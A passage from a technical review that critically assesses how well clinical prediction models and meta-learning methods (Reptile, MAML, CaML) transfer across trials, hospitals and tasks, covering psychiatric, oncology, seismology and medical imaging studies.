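The number of patients per predictor alone does not explain the difference. CATIE and the largest pooled training set of Chekroud and colleagues both had 6.5 patients per predictor, but the pooled models averaged only 0.54.

A more likely reason is the wider range of initial severity in CATIE and EUFEST. Remission requires low symptom scores at follow-up, so patients who start with mild symptoms need to improve less. This relation probably holds in most trials, which makes initial severity a stable feature. Initial severity is also more useful when it varies more between patients.

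Other outcomes in the same study support this explanation. Models predicted how severe patients' symptoms would be more accurately than how much they would improve. The CATIE model's predictions of the total symptom score at three months correlated with the actual scores at 0.68 in CATIE and 0.40 in EUFEST. Predictions of the percentage change in symptoms had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.23, whether the test patients came from the same trial or the other one. Models that predicted whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% were weak within each trial and failed in the other.

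Coutts and colleagues argue that the models' accuracy does not come from initial severity alone. They divided patients into quarters by severity and found that the CATIE model's balanced accuracy was 60% to 62% in the middle two quarters, compared with 50% to 57% in the mildest and most severe. However, a model that used only severity could produce the same pattern, because it would predict remission for nearly everyone in the mildest quarter and almost nobody in the most severe, giving a balanced accuracy of about 50% in both. The EUFEST model is better evidence for their view, because its balanced accuracy was 67% to 69% in the first and third quarters.

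Results from other psychosis research vary just as much. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a review, found four studies that tested their models on outside data, and all four reported a decline in performance. Accuracy fell by only 2.3% in one study, while balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3% in another.

### Antidepressant trials

In *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) used data from two trials of similar drugs. They included 138 patients who took escitalopram in the Canadian trial CANBIND-1 and 110 who took sertraline from the start in the American trial EMBARC. The models predicted whether a patient's depression score would fall by at least half, usually after eight weeks.

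Models using six clinical predictors, such as age, employment and initial severity, had an AUC of 0.58 when trained on Canadian data and tested on US data, and 0.59 in the other direction. Adding brain-scan measures of how activity in one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, varied with activity elsewhere in the brain raised the AUCs to 0.62 and 0.66. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.72 for the AUC of 0.62, so the gain of 0.04 is well within the uncertainty of the test.

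The 0.66 is less trustworthy because the test patients' outcomes helped to select the predictors. Zhukovsky and colleagues explain in their supplement that the model trained on the American patients could use only brain measures that had already proved useful in the Canadian trial, on which it was tested. The 0.62 does not have this problem. They also report that they preferred balanced accuracies at which sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 0.55. If they used the test results to make that choice, the published values of 61% to 71% for the models with these brain measures are too high.

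Early improvement was more useful than the scans. When the clinical model also included the change in depression score after two weeks of treatment, its AUC was 0.68 in the American trial and 0.66 in the Canadian one. A doctor could use such a model to decide whether to continue a treatment, but not to choose the first drug.

The models may also predict recovery in general rather than the effect of a drug. The Canadian clinical model had an AUC of 0.63 for American patients on placebo, no worse than its 0.58 for those on sertraline. Other evidence suggests the drug does matter. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (a 2026 review) describes a study by Iniesta and colleagues in which models trained on patients taking escitalopram explained almost none of the variation in outcomes among patients taking nortriptyline, and vice versa. The review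 warns, however, that differences between treatment arms may be due to chance.

### Predicting who benefits from a treatment

To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how much better a patient would do with it than without it. This is harder to predict than the outcome itself, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 such methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients.

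One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, pairs treated patients with untreated patients who have similar predicted effects. It is the probability that, given two such pairs with different observed benefits, the model predicts the larger benefit for the pair that had it. Random guessing would score 0.5. One method based on random forests scored 0.972 on its training patients and 0.491 on other patients from the same trial. None of the 17 methods scored above 0.524 on those other patients.

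The methods also failed when Chen and colleagues trained them on one trial and tested them on the other. They had already failed on the random split, so this result isn't evidence of a failure to transfer between the two populations. Aspirin may have a similar effect on most patients, which would leave little variation for any method to find. Even simple models predicted the patients' outcomes well, so good prediction of outcomes isn't evidence that a model can identify who benefits.

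### Depression severity in ten groups

The most consistent transfer comes from an easier problem, estimating the severity of depression. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, used data from 3,021 people in ten groups, including inpatients, outpatients and members of the general population. They trained an elastic net with 76 predictors on 366 inpatients from one hospital. In cross-validation, its estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the patients' own reports. They then trained a simpler model on the five most important predictors: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical symptoms, and emotional abuse in childhood.

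The simpler model had a correlation of 0.60 across the nine other groups. By group, the correlation was lowest (0.48) in the general population, where only two of the five predictors were available, and highest (0.73) in other inpatients from the hospital that supplied the training data.

The model estimated how depressed people were when they supplied the predictors, not the future course of their illness. Neuroticism and poor functioning also overlap with depression, which helps explain why the relation held in every group. When Richter and colleagues used the model to predict severity after treatment in five groups, the correlation between predicted and observed severity was 0.50 overall but only 0.20 in one group.

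They also tried to identify patients who would be severely depressed both before and after treatment, which is closer to the antipsychotic studies. With each site held out in turn, balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. Only 91 patients were severely depressed at both times, so chance may explain much of that range.

### How much another training method could gain

In every cross-trial test, researchers applied the trained model to the new trial without adapting it to that trial's outcomes. The results therefore apply to a new group from which no data are available in advance. They do not show how much a few labelled patients from that group would help, or whether fine-tuning from a meta-learned initialisation would help more than ordinary fine-tuning.

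The results give a rough idea of how much a method that only reduces shift loss could gain. In the five antipsychotic trials, eliminating shift loss would have raised balanced accuracy from 0.54 to about 0.60. In CATIE, closing the gap between the imported and local models would have added 3.3 points, and in EUFEST there was no such gap. To gain more, a method would also have to improve predictions within a trial.

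Changing the predictors or the type of model can improve performance. In Hieronymus and colleagues' comparison, leaving out the random columns improved the elastic net by 0.04 and the random forest by 0.08. With 33 predictors, the elastic net had a balanced accuracy of 0.58 to 0.59 on random test sets, depending on the number of training patients, while a combination of five models had 0.60 to 0.63. A fair test of meta-learning therefore needs a comparison model with well-chosen predictors, because a gain over an overfitted model with 217 predictors could come from regularisation alone.

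## Small human studies that report gains from meta-learning

None of the cross-trial tests included meta-learning, but two studies of small human datasets report that it improves predictions. One predicted the effects of fitness programmes and changes in hospital workers' mood, and the other predicted whether lung tumours would respond to drugs. A much larger study of drug side effects trained a model on hundreds of treatments instead of one or two.

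### Three datasets with held-out treatment groups

Jiang, Lerman and Ferrara (2022), in *Zero-Shot Meta-Learning for Small-Scale Data From Human Subjects*, tried to predict how people would respond to a treatment without training on target outcomes from anyone who had received it. They used three datasets and held out one group at a time. The results below come from the 2023 revision.

| Dataset | People | Held-out groups | Target outcomes |
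|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | 176 students | Fitness training (53); fitness and cognitive training (66); fitness, cognitive training and meditation (57) | Change in five fitness tests |
| PHITE | 66 volunteers | Moderate and high-intensity exercise (33 each) | Change in three fitness tests |
| TILES | 127 hospital workers, 4,371 person-days | Days with a minor positive (103), minor negative (210) or major negative event (45) | Change in positive and negative mood since the day before |

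SHARP and PHITE assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike before treatment, apart from chance differences. New hospitals or trials usually differ in their patients too, which makes transfer harder.

TILES has no treatments. Jiang and colleagues grouped days rather than people, by whether the worker had reported an unusual event. The 4,013 days without such an event always stayed in the training data. One worker can have days in several groups, so holding out a group did not mean testing on new people. The inputs also included sensor readings from the day after the event, so the model could not have forecast a worker's mood.

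### Learning about a group from its other outcomes

The method represents each treatment group by an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns during training. The network cannot learn the held-out group's embedding from the target outcome, because that outcome is unknown for everyone in the group. Jiang and colleagues therefore also train the network on other measurements taken after the treatment, which are available for every group. In their example, a fitness group takes a running test and a diet group does not. If both groups have similar measurements of other kinds, these may show how the effects of the two programmes differ.

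The procedure is a variant of Reptile:

1. Choose one of the other outcomes and draw 5 to 15 people from each group.
2. Train the network on the people from the training groups, then on those from the held-out group.
3. Move the starting weights, including the embeddings, part of the way towards the resulting weights.
4. After 20 to 100 rounds, train the network on the target outcome using everyone in the training groups, and apply it to the held-out group.

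The paper prints the update in step 3 as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon(\theta - \tilde\theta)$$

which has the opposite sign to Reptile's. In the earlier example, where Reptile moves a starting weight from 2 to 2.3, the printed rule gives 1.7. Repeating the printed rule would push the weights further and further from useful values, so it is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method needs to correct it.

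The embedding may have contributed less to the results than its role in the method suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe a single final layer that combines it with features computed from the person's data. The score is then

$$\text{score} = u \cdot f(x) + v \cdot e + c$$

where f(x) stands for the person's features, e is the group's embedding, and u, v and c are weights. Everyone in the held-out group has the same embedding, so v·e adds the same amount to every score and cannot change their order or the AUC within the group. Unless the network had further layers after this point, knowing the average effect of a treatment could not have raised the AUC in SHARP or PHITE.

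Any gain there would have to come from better features, which the network could have learned from many related outcomes. The embeddings might have helped indirectly by accounting for average differences between groups during training.

Holding out one of PHITE's two groups leaves only one for training, so the target outcome's training data can't show how a different embedding should change the prediction. The prediction therefore relies on the assumption that the target outcome responds to the treatment much as the other outcomes did.

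### The reported gains

For SHARP and PHITE, the models predicted whether each fitness score would rise. Jiang and colleagues report gains as percentages over an AUC of 0.50, so a gain of 20% means an AUC of 0.60. Their method gained about 20% on average in SHARP, close to 30% in the group that did only fitness training, and a little over 20% in PHITE. In every held-out group, it had a higher average AUC than all five baselines: logistic regression, nearest neighbours and three methods that combine decision trees.

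Most of the advantage in SHARP came from long jump, push-ups and rowers (a kind of sit-up), the three tests on which the groups' improvements differed significantly. On long jump, every baseline had an average AUC below 0.50. On the 1.5-mile run and the shuttle run, the method was neither the best nor the worst.

Such low values could easily be due to chance. If half of each group improved, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 for one outcome in one SHARP group and about 0.04 for the average over the three groups. All five baselines were also tested on the same people, so an unusual set of long jumpers could have put all five below 0.50.

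The average AUC of 0.60 for SHARP is more reliable. Its standard error is between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how closely the five outcomes are related, so the method probably did better than guessing. The standard error for PHITE is between 0.04 and 0.07, so chance is a more plausible explanation for its result.

In TILES, the method was the best at predicting mood changes on days with a major negative event. Its mean squared error was more than 60% lower than that of a rule that always predicted the average change in the training data. On days with minor events, other models did better. Predicting a group's average correctly lowers squared error but does not improve AUC, and mood changed most on the major negative days. If the average change on those days differed from the training average by 1.2 standard deviations, correcting the average alone would reduce the error by 60%, even if the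 model could not tell workers apart. That would still be useful, and it is what the embedding is meant to learn, but the result is based on 45 days.

### Information from the held-out group

Only the target outcomes of the held-out groups were missing from training; their input features and other post-treatment outcomes were available. This gives the model more information than unlabelled data, but less than a few labelled examples of the target outcome. The method could suit a trial that measured one outcome in only some of its arms, but it could not make predictions for a hospital before anyone there had been treated, because there would be no post-treatment measurements to learn from.

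The extra outcomes also make the comparison with the baselines hard to interpret. Someone whose aerobic capacity rose during a fitness programme probably improved at running too, and a random forest could use that information if given it as an input. The paper does not report whether the baselines received the extra outcomes as inputs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their own network without meta-training, and its AUC was sometimes below 0.50. That network had not trained on the other outcomes, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of Reptile from the benefit of the extra data. Training the same network jointly on all the outcomes would have separated the two.

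They included no other meta-learning method, saying that none applied to their problem. However, MLDG, described earlier, needs no labels from the new group, so they could have tried it on SHARP, which has two training groups in each round, though not on PHITE, which has one.

The held-out outcomes also influenced the choice of model. According to the appendix, Jiang and colleagues selected the best settings by cross-validation "over all test groups and all target variables". This inflates every model's score, probably more for models with more settings to try. The ranges listed for the meta-learner allow more than 13 million combinations, of which they tried a random selection. If 50 useless settings had independent scores with a standard error of 0.03, the best would reach an AUC of about 0.57 on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because settings tested on the same people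 have correlated scores. Choosing settings using only the training groups would have avoided this inflation.

Government regulations prevented the release of the datasets, so outside researchers cannot easily check how much each of these problems matters. There appears to be no independent replication.

### Whether the smaller gap shows resistance to overfitting

Jiang and colleagues also plotted the gap between test and training AUC for each model. The gap was large for the baselines and smaller for their method, which they interpret as resistance to overfitting.

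The gap between training and test performance depends on how closely a model fits its training data, and some models fit very closely by design. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) noticed that random forests for diagnosing ovarian cancer had training AUCs close to 1 but still performed competitively on test data. They simulated 48 scenarios in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* and found that forests often rank their training patients almost perfectly without much effect on the test AUC, so a large gap is normal for a random forest.

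The meta-learner probably had a small gap between training and held-out AUC partly because it fitted its training data weakly. A model with a held-out AUC of about 0.60 and almost no gap must also have a training AUC of about 0.60. The listed settings allowed only one, two or five training iterations, and stopping this early regularises a model by leaving it little opportunity to fit the data closely.

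A model that had learned nothing would have a held-out AUC of 0.50, so a weak fit to the training data does not explain the whole result. The higher held-out AUCs are the main evidence for the method, and the gap between training and held-out AUC adds little to them. A comparison with baselines that fit the training data equally weakly would show whether meta-learning did more than limit the fit.

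### A related method in a psychosis trial

Meta-matching also learns from other outcomes, but takes them from large outside datasets. *Multilayer meta-matching* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict 229 traits, such as cognitive scores, from scans of brain activity in five datasets of 862 to 36,834 people each. Researchers then apply these models to everyone in a small study and use the predicted traits as inputs to a simple regression. On two further datasets of healthy adults, this worked much better than a regression on the scans alone.

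In *Functional Coupling and Longitudinal Outcome Prediction in First-Episode Psychosis*, Pope, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested the same pretrained models on patients from a small trial of antipsychotic drugs. They predicted changes in symptoms and everyday functioning after six and twelve months, with 45 to 49 patients for each prediction. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from −0.16 to 0.24, and none was statistically significant. The correlations averaged 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a regression on the scans alone.

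With so few patients, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit. Pope and colleagues note that meta-matching helps only if the new outcome is strongly correlated with at least one of the original traits. None of the 229 original traits was a measure of change over time, which may explain the poor result. Jiang and colleagues' method also depends on finding related outcomes. These come from the same people and the same treatment, which is an advantage, but the method has far fewer people to learn from.

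### MAML for lung cancer treatment

Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MAML-residual transformer for few-shot prediction of targeted therapy response in NSCLC*, used data from 300 patients at one Chinese hospital. All had non-small cell lung cancer with an EGFR gene mutation and received drugs that target it. The model used 1,042 measurements of the tumour on CT scans to predict whether the cancer would shrink (a partial response) or progress. The problem is harder in practice because the study had no category for stable disease, and doctors do not know in advance whose tumour will stay the same size.

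The model was a transformer, a kind of neural network that learns how its inputs relate to one another, and its starting weights came from MAML. Each training task had 40 patients, with five from each outcome class in the support set and fifteen from each in the query set.

| Method | AUC with 50 patients | AUC with 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with MAML | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Joint training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
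| Transfer learning | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer without MAML | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Meta-learning had an advantage of 0.12 over joint training with 50 patients, but no advantage with 300. This fits the idea that good starting weights matter most when data are scarce, but there are several reasons for caution.

The paper does not explain how joint training differs from training the transformer without MAML. Both appear to be ordinary supervised training on data from one hospital, yet their AUCs with 50 patients differ by 0.20. This difference is larger than the gain attributed to meta-learning, so chance or details of the training must have had a large effect.

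MAML's gain is also smaller against a stronger baseline. CatBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, reached 0.72 with 50 patients, 0.04 below MAML. A prototypical network, which assigns each case to the class whose average features are closest, reached 0.71. By contrast, prototypical networks consistently outperformed MAML in *A Comparative Evaluation of Meta-Learning Models*, a study of chest X-rays with five, seven or ten labelled images per class.

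The number of test patients in the 50-patient experiment is unclear. The main test used 60 of the 300 patients, 28 with a partial response and 32 with progression. If the same 60 were used again, the AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the 0.12 difference from joint training has a standard error of about 0.07, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUCs. If about ten of the 50 patients were held out for testing instead, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.16.

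Even the AUC of 0.93 may be slightly too high. Across six random splits of the 300 patients, the AUC averaged 0.915 and ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. Lu, Ren and colleagues stopped training when the AUC on a validation set no longer improved, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test set for validation, the test results influenced when training stopped.

### Tasks resampled from one hospital

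Lu, Ren and colleagues define a task as a patient subgroup or a molecular profile, but they acknowledge that they made all the tasks by drawing patients at random from the same hospital. The tasks therefore differed only by chance. If the task size stayed at 40 in the experiment with 50 patients, each task contained at least four-fifths of the patients.

Resampled tasks contain no examples of how hospitals differ, but they can reduce overfitting to individual patients. That could explain an advantage that appears with 50 patients and disappears with 300.

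The external test was on 17 patients from a hospital in Chengdu, which used different scanners. Lu, Ren and colleagues applied the trained model without fine-tuning, so it used no labels from the new group. The AUC was 0.85 for MAML, 0.81 for joint training and 0.76 for transfer learning.

The paper probably swapped its counts of patients with a partial response and patients with progression. It lists eight with a partial response and nine with progression, and reports that the model identified every patient with a response and 75% of those with progression. But 75% is impossible with nine patients, since six out of nine is 67% and seven is 78%. If nine patients had a response and eight had progression, identifying six of the eight gives 75%, and the overall accuracy is 15 out of 17, or 88%, as reported.

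Either way there are 72 pairs of one positive and one negative. The standard error of the AUC is about 0.10, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.65 to 1. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 61 correctly ordered pairs, and 0.81 to about 58. Meta-learning's advantage over joint training at the new hospital is therefore about three pairs, and a change in one patient's score could eliminate it. The result suggests that the model can still rank patients to some extent at another hospital, but it provides almost no evidence that MAML was responsible.

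*MetaComb* (2026), a related study with even fewer patients, used MAML to transfer predictions of how cells respond to drug combinations from laboratory cell lines to blood samples from three people with leukaemia. It fine-tuned the model on half of each person's results and tested it on the other half, so there were only three new groups, and the model had labelled data from each.

### CaML and hundreds of drugs

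Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues (2023) had far more treatments to learn from in *Zero-shot causal learning*. Their method, CaML, predicts a drug's effect on a patient when no data exist on anyone who has taken it. They tested it on insurance claims from 30.6 million Americans, covering 745 drugs. The outcome was pancytopenia, a dangerous shortage of all types of blood cell, within 90 days of the first prescription.

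CaML treats each drug as a task and trains in three steps:

1. Choose a drug and collect patients who took it and patients who did not.
2. Estimate the drug's effect on each patient who took it. The estimate is the patient's actual outcome minus the outcome that a separate model predicts for a similar patient without the drug.
3. Train one network with Reptile to predict these estimates from the patient's medical history and a description of the drug.

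The description is a list of 256 numbers computed from a database of biomedical relationships, such as which proteins a drug acts on. The network can make predictions from a new drug's description without further training. Jiang and colleagues' method has to learn a treatment's embedding from people who received it, whereas CaML's description can be ready before anyone takes the drug. CaML works only if drugs with similar descriptions have similar effects. The network also needs to train on many drugs to learn which similarities matter, so the one or two training treatments in the fitness studies would not be enough.

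Nilforoshan and colleagues held out ten drugs and removed from training everyone who had ever taken any of them. This makes the new group much more independent of the training data than in the fitness studies. For each drug, they ranked the patients who took it by predicted effect and measured how much larger the estimated effect was among the highest-ranked patients than among all of them.

| Method | Highest-ranked 0.1% | Highest-ranked 1% |
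|---|---|---|
| CaML | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| CaML without Reptile | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| RA-learner, trained on the test drug itself | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Among the 0.1% of patients whom CaML ranked highest, a drug raised the risk of pancytopenia by 48 percentage points more than it did on average. CaML did about as well as the best of seven methods trained on patients who had taken the test drug, and better than the other six. It also ranked patients well for pairs of unseen drugs, although it had trained only on single drugs.

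These figures depend on the assumption that medical records capture the important differences between patients who take a drug and those who do not. All ten test drugs were already known to cause pancytopenia, so the test does not show whether CaML would recognise a harmless drug.

The version without Reptile is the most informative comparison for meta-learning, because it used the same data and drug descriptions. Removing Reptile lowered the scores by 15% to 22%. In a second experiment, CaML predicted how about 10,000 chemical compounds would change gene activity in 99 cancer cell lines. Reptile made almost no difference there, as the average squared error was 3.56 with it and 3.57 without it.

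Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that Reptile helped more with the insurance data because each drug had hundreds of thousands of patients, so the network could take many steps on one drug without reusing data. Each compound in the cell experiment had fewer than 100 examples. If this explanation is right, Reptile should help less in studies with a few dozen people per group. Most of CaML's ability to handle new drugs came from the drug descriptions and the number of training drugs, which ordinary training could also use.

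Their theory supports training on many treatments. They proved an upper limit on the error for new treatments that shrinks as the number of training treatments grows. Adding patients per treatment reduces only part of that limit. The proof covers the version without Reptile.

### Later work on related tasks and new treatments

*Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning under Assay Heterogeneity* (2026) predicted the results of laboratory tests of drug molecules, and found that adding less closely related tests to the training tasks could make meta-learning worse. The best method took account of how closely the tests were related, and could draw on tests of similar proteins when the training data contained no tests of the target protein. CaML's drug descriptions have a similar purpose, but Jiang and colleagues had too few treatments to learn which ones were alike.

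*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes pretrained networks that estimate treatment effects by taking an entirely new dataset as input, without changing their weights. Such a network still needs outcomes from people who received the new treatment and people who did not, so it addresses a different problem from CaML. It could suit a small trial that already has results, where the alternative would be to fine-tune a model on a few dozen patients.

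## Controlled comparisons of meta-learning and fine-tuning

The small human studies could not show how much of their gains came from meta-learning, because the methods they compared often differed in other ways. A controlled comparison gives every method the same network, training tasks and labelled examples from the new task. The most informative baseline is joint training followed by fine-tuning, which also learns from other tasks but does not optimise the weights for adaptation.

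One of the most thorough comparisons comes from seismology. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) trained networks to tell whether a five-second recording of ground motion contains an earthquake or only background noise. They compared Reptile, first-order MAML, joint training with fine-tuning, and training from scratch on the new task alone.

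### Earthquake recordings as tasks

The main dataset has 243 tasks with 420 recordings each. Half the recordings in a task contain a simulated earthquake hidden in real noise with five times its power, and the rest contain only noise. The tasks differ in five settings of the simulator, including the shape of the earthquake's pulse and the speed at which waves travel through the ground. Each setting has three levels, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

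The classes are the same in every task, and only the signals change. The tasks therefore resemble predicting the same outcome at different hospitals, whereas in miniImageNet the classes change from task to task. Because there are equal numbers of both kinds of recording, accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

To make the test tasks unlike the training tasks, Myren and colleagues trained a separate network on each task, measured how similarly each pair of networks represented the same recordings, and grouped the tasks by this similarity. They used the 102 tasks on one side of the largest division for testing and the other 141 for training and validation. Networks trained on single tasks from the training side were much less accurate on the test side, so the division did create a shift that affected accuracy.

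Another 35 test tasks each contain 300 recordings of real earthquakes and 300 of noise. The tasks differ in how clearly the earthquakes stand out from the noise. All the training earthquakes were simulated, so these tasks were the harder test of transfer.

The experiment varied the size of the network and the amount of data:

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 389; 3,921; 24,593; 274,017 |
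| Labelled recordings per class from each training task | 10 to 100 |
| Labelled recordings per class from the new task, for fine-tuning | 1, 5, 10 or 50 |

Even the smallest training set contained 2,820 recordings from 141 tasks. That is little data for deep learning, but it covers far more groups than a study of four hospitals.

### When meta-learning had the advantage

On the real earthquakes, Reptile and first-order MAML were at least as accurate as joint training in nearly every condition, and their lead was clearest when training or fine-tuning data were scarce. Results on the simulated test tasks were more mixed. Meta-learning usually did at least as well as joint training with small networks and little data, but joint training caught up, and sometimes overtook it, as the networks and datasets grew. Myren and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not list them, so the direction of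 these differences is clearer than their size.

The meta-learned networks also adapted faster. They usually matched or beat joint training within the first five rounds of fine-tuning, and overfitting in later rounds hurt their performance less. Neither meta-learning method was clearly better, although Reptile did at least as well as first-order MAML in most conditions. The comparison somewhat favoured Reptile, because each of its rounds normally contained five gradient steps, compared with one for first-order MAML.

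Myren and colleagues tested each network after each of 20 rounds and used its best accuracy to compare the methods. That accuracy is hard to reproduce in practice, because someone with ten labelled recordings would not know which round was best without setting some of them aside for validation.

This way of scoring probably favoured joint training. In one condition, with 24,593 weights and one labelled recording per class, joint training eventually did better than meta-learning on the simulated tasks, but its accuracy then fell as it overfitted. The comparison used its peak accuracy. If every method had stopped after a number of rounds chosen on the validation tasks, the more stable meta-learned networks might have had a larger lead.

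### Why training from scratch won on real earthquakes

Meta-learning and joint training both beat training from scratch on the real earthquakes with at most 20 labelled recordings per class from each training task and at least five per class from the new one. With much larger training sets, training from scratch beat both. Myren and colleagues suggest that networks trained on more simulated data become "dug-in", so they need more new examples to adapt to a very different task.

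A simpler possible explanation is that training from scratch won because it had more labelled recordings from the new task. Myren and colleagues increased the number of these recordings used to train from scratch in step with the size of the training sets. By their description, it rose from 15 to 150 per class, whereas fine-tuning never used more than 50. To separate the two explanations, both approaches would need the same labelled recordings.

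The same difference in labels makes the favourable result more impressive, because a network fine-tuned on five labelled recordings per class beat one trained from scratch on 15 or 30. If this held for hospitals, a hospital with ten labelled patients would gain from other hospitals' data, while one with 300 might do better with a model trained only on its own data.

### Whether varied training tasks help

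Researchers often assume that more varied training tasks make a meta-learned model more general. Myren and colleagues tested this by changing how often each training task was drawn. They compared drawing all tasks equally often with giving each task a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of divisions between it and the top of the similarity tree. If one of eight tasks is unusual and splits off at the first division, its weight is 1/2, so training draws it about half the time instead of one time in eight.

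Giving more weight to unusual training tasks raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, because those tasks were more similar than average to the earthquakes. It lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, because they were less similar than average to those.

By the same logic, adding an unusual hospital to a training set should help most if the target hospital is unusual in the same way. This would be hard to know in advance, because the similarity measure required a network trained on each test task's own labels, and a hospital with ten labelled patients would have too few to train one. The measure was also imperfect, since fine-tuning took longer on the real earthquakes than their rating of moderate similarity to the simulated ones would suggest.

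The experiment kept the number of training tasks fixed, so it does not show how meta-learning would perform with only a few groups.

### Why meta-learned weights can transfer poorly

Earlier research on photographs found that MAML and Reptile often beat fine-tuning on tasks like those used in training, but could lose to it on tasks that differed more from them. A likely reason is that MAML's objective, unlike that of joint training, leaves out the loss before adaptation. Reptile lies between the two because its updates depend on the loss at every adaptation step.

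A small network cannot store every feature that might be useful, so it benefits from weights that are easy to adapt. A larger network has room for many features, and joint training tends to preserve any that help separate the training classes. MAML is trained to separate only the few classes in each task, so it can miss features that a distant task would require.

One way to check for narrow features is to freeze every layer but the last and train a new last layer to tell all the test classes apart at once. Jointly trained networks do best on this check, and MAML's features become less useful for it as the network gets deeper. But across methods, networks that do well on it are not reliably better at learning a new task from one example per class, so narrow features are only a partial explanation.

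MAML also becomes specialised to the number of examples per class in its training tasks. Training it on tasks with many examples per class makes it worse at learning miniImageNet tasks from a single example, because those training tasks do less to discourage overfitting. Researchers who expect ten labelled patients from a new hospital should therefore also train with support sets of about ten patients.

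### Rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, showed that a method's rank can depend on how the test tasks relate to the training tasks. They call a test in-distribution if both sets of tasks are drawn at random from the same population, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A held-out group can be either. In one of their in-distribution tests, each task was to recognise one person's handwriting, and they divided about 3,500 writers at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test writers were new but came from the same population. A new hospital drawn at random from the same national list as the training hospitals would also be in-distribution, while the rural clinic discussed earlier would be out-of-distribution.

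Most image benchmarks are out-of-distribution in this sense, because the test classes never appear in training. Setlur and colleagues compared miniImageNet with an in-distribution test in which each task was to recognise shoes with a particular pair of attributes, which represented one shopper's taste. All the methods received five labelled examples per class.

| Method | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks | Shoes, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet |
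|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression on learned features | 85.6% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Support vector machine on learned features | 85.1% | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | 80.1% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

The top three methods rank in the opposite order on miniImageNet. First-order MAML came last each time, but it trailed the prototypical network by 6.4 points on the shoes with 1,000 training tasks and by only 0.3 points on miniImageNet.

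In the shoe experiments, cutting the number of training tasks from 1,000 to 50 lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points for every method. A study with three training hospitals has far fewer groups, though its hospitals might differ from each other less than shoppers' tastes do.

Setlur and colleagues then tested both kinds of generalisation on the same image benchmarks, using new photographs of the training classes and photographs of new classes. Two methods that relied on ordinary supervised pretraining beat every meta-learning method on the new classes, but they did not beat the best meta-learning methods on the training classes. This fits the idea that meta-learning specialises in the kinds of task it was trained on.

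A distribution shift does not always change the ranking. When the shoe tasks used attributes that were absent from training, the prototypical network still scored highest, at 74.7%, and first-order MAML still scored lowest, at 68.1%. Knowing that a test is out-of-distribution is therefore not enough to predict which method will perform best.

### How many test groups a comparison needs

Setlur and colleagues also found reason to distrust small differences between methods. Researchers normally save a model at many points during training and keep the version that does best on validation tasks. If those tasks differ from the test tasks, they may keep a version that is not the best on the test tasks. On the FC-100 benchmark, the version chosen this way scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower in test accuracy than the best saved version. The differences between methods were often below 1.5 points.

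The choice of test classes can also reverse a result. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by half a percentage point over 120 new classes. They drew 100 random sets of 20 classes, the number of test classes in several popular benchmarks, and compared the models on each set. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the draws. Each comparison used 20,000 tasks, so the reversals came almost entirely from the choice of classes. In a similar experiment with 552 new classes, the worse model scored higher 20% of the time with 20 test classes but never with 160.

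Even if thousands of test tasks were drawn from a few hospitals, the result would likewise depend on which hospitals were in the study. A half-point difference between two methods on four held-out hospitals would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

### Medical images

In medical imaging, meta-learning can be tested against a strong and easily obtained alternative, networks already trained on everyday photographs. *A comprehensive and easy-to-use multi-domain multi-task medical imaging meta-dataset* (Woerner, Jaques and Baumgartner, 2025) presents MedIMeta, a collection of 19 datasets with 54 tasks. The images cover ten domains, such as chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina.

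Woerner and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and excluded from training every dataset from the same domain or with the same patients. Each method then fine-tuned a network on five labelled images per class from the held-out dataset. The simplest method started from weights trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which miniImageNet comes. The other two first trained on the remaining medical tasks, one jointly and one with a version of MAML. They repeated each test 100 times with different images. The AUCs below are for ResNet-18, the network they used with all three methods.

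| Held-out dataset | ImageNet weights | Joint training on medical tasks | MAML on medical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells in leukaemia | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.703 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.615 |
| Retinal diseases | 0.751 | 0.642 | 0.584 |
| Pneumonia in children | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.909 |
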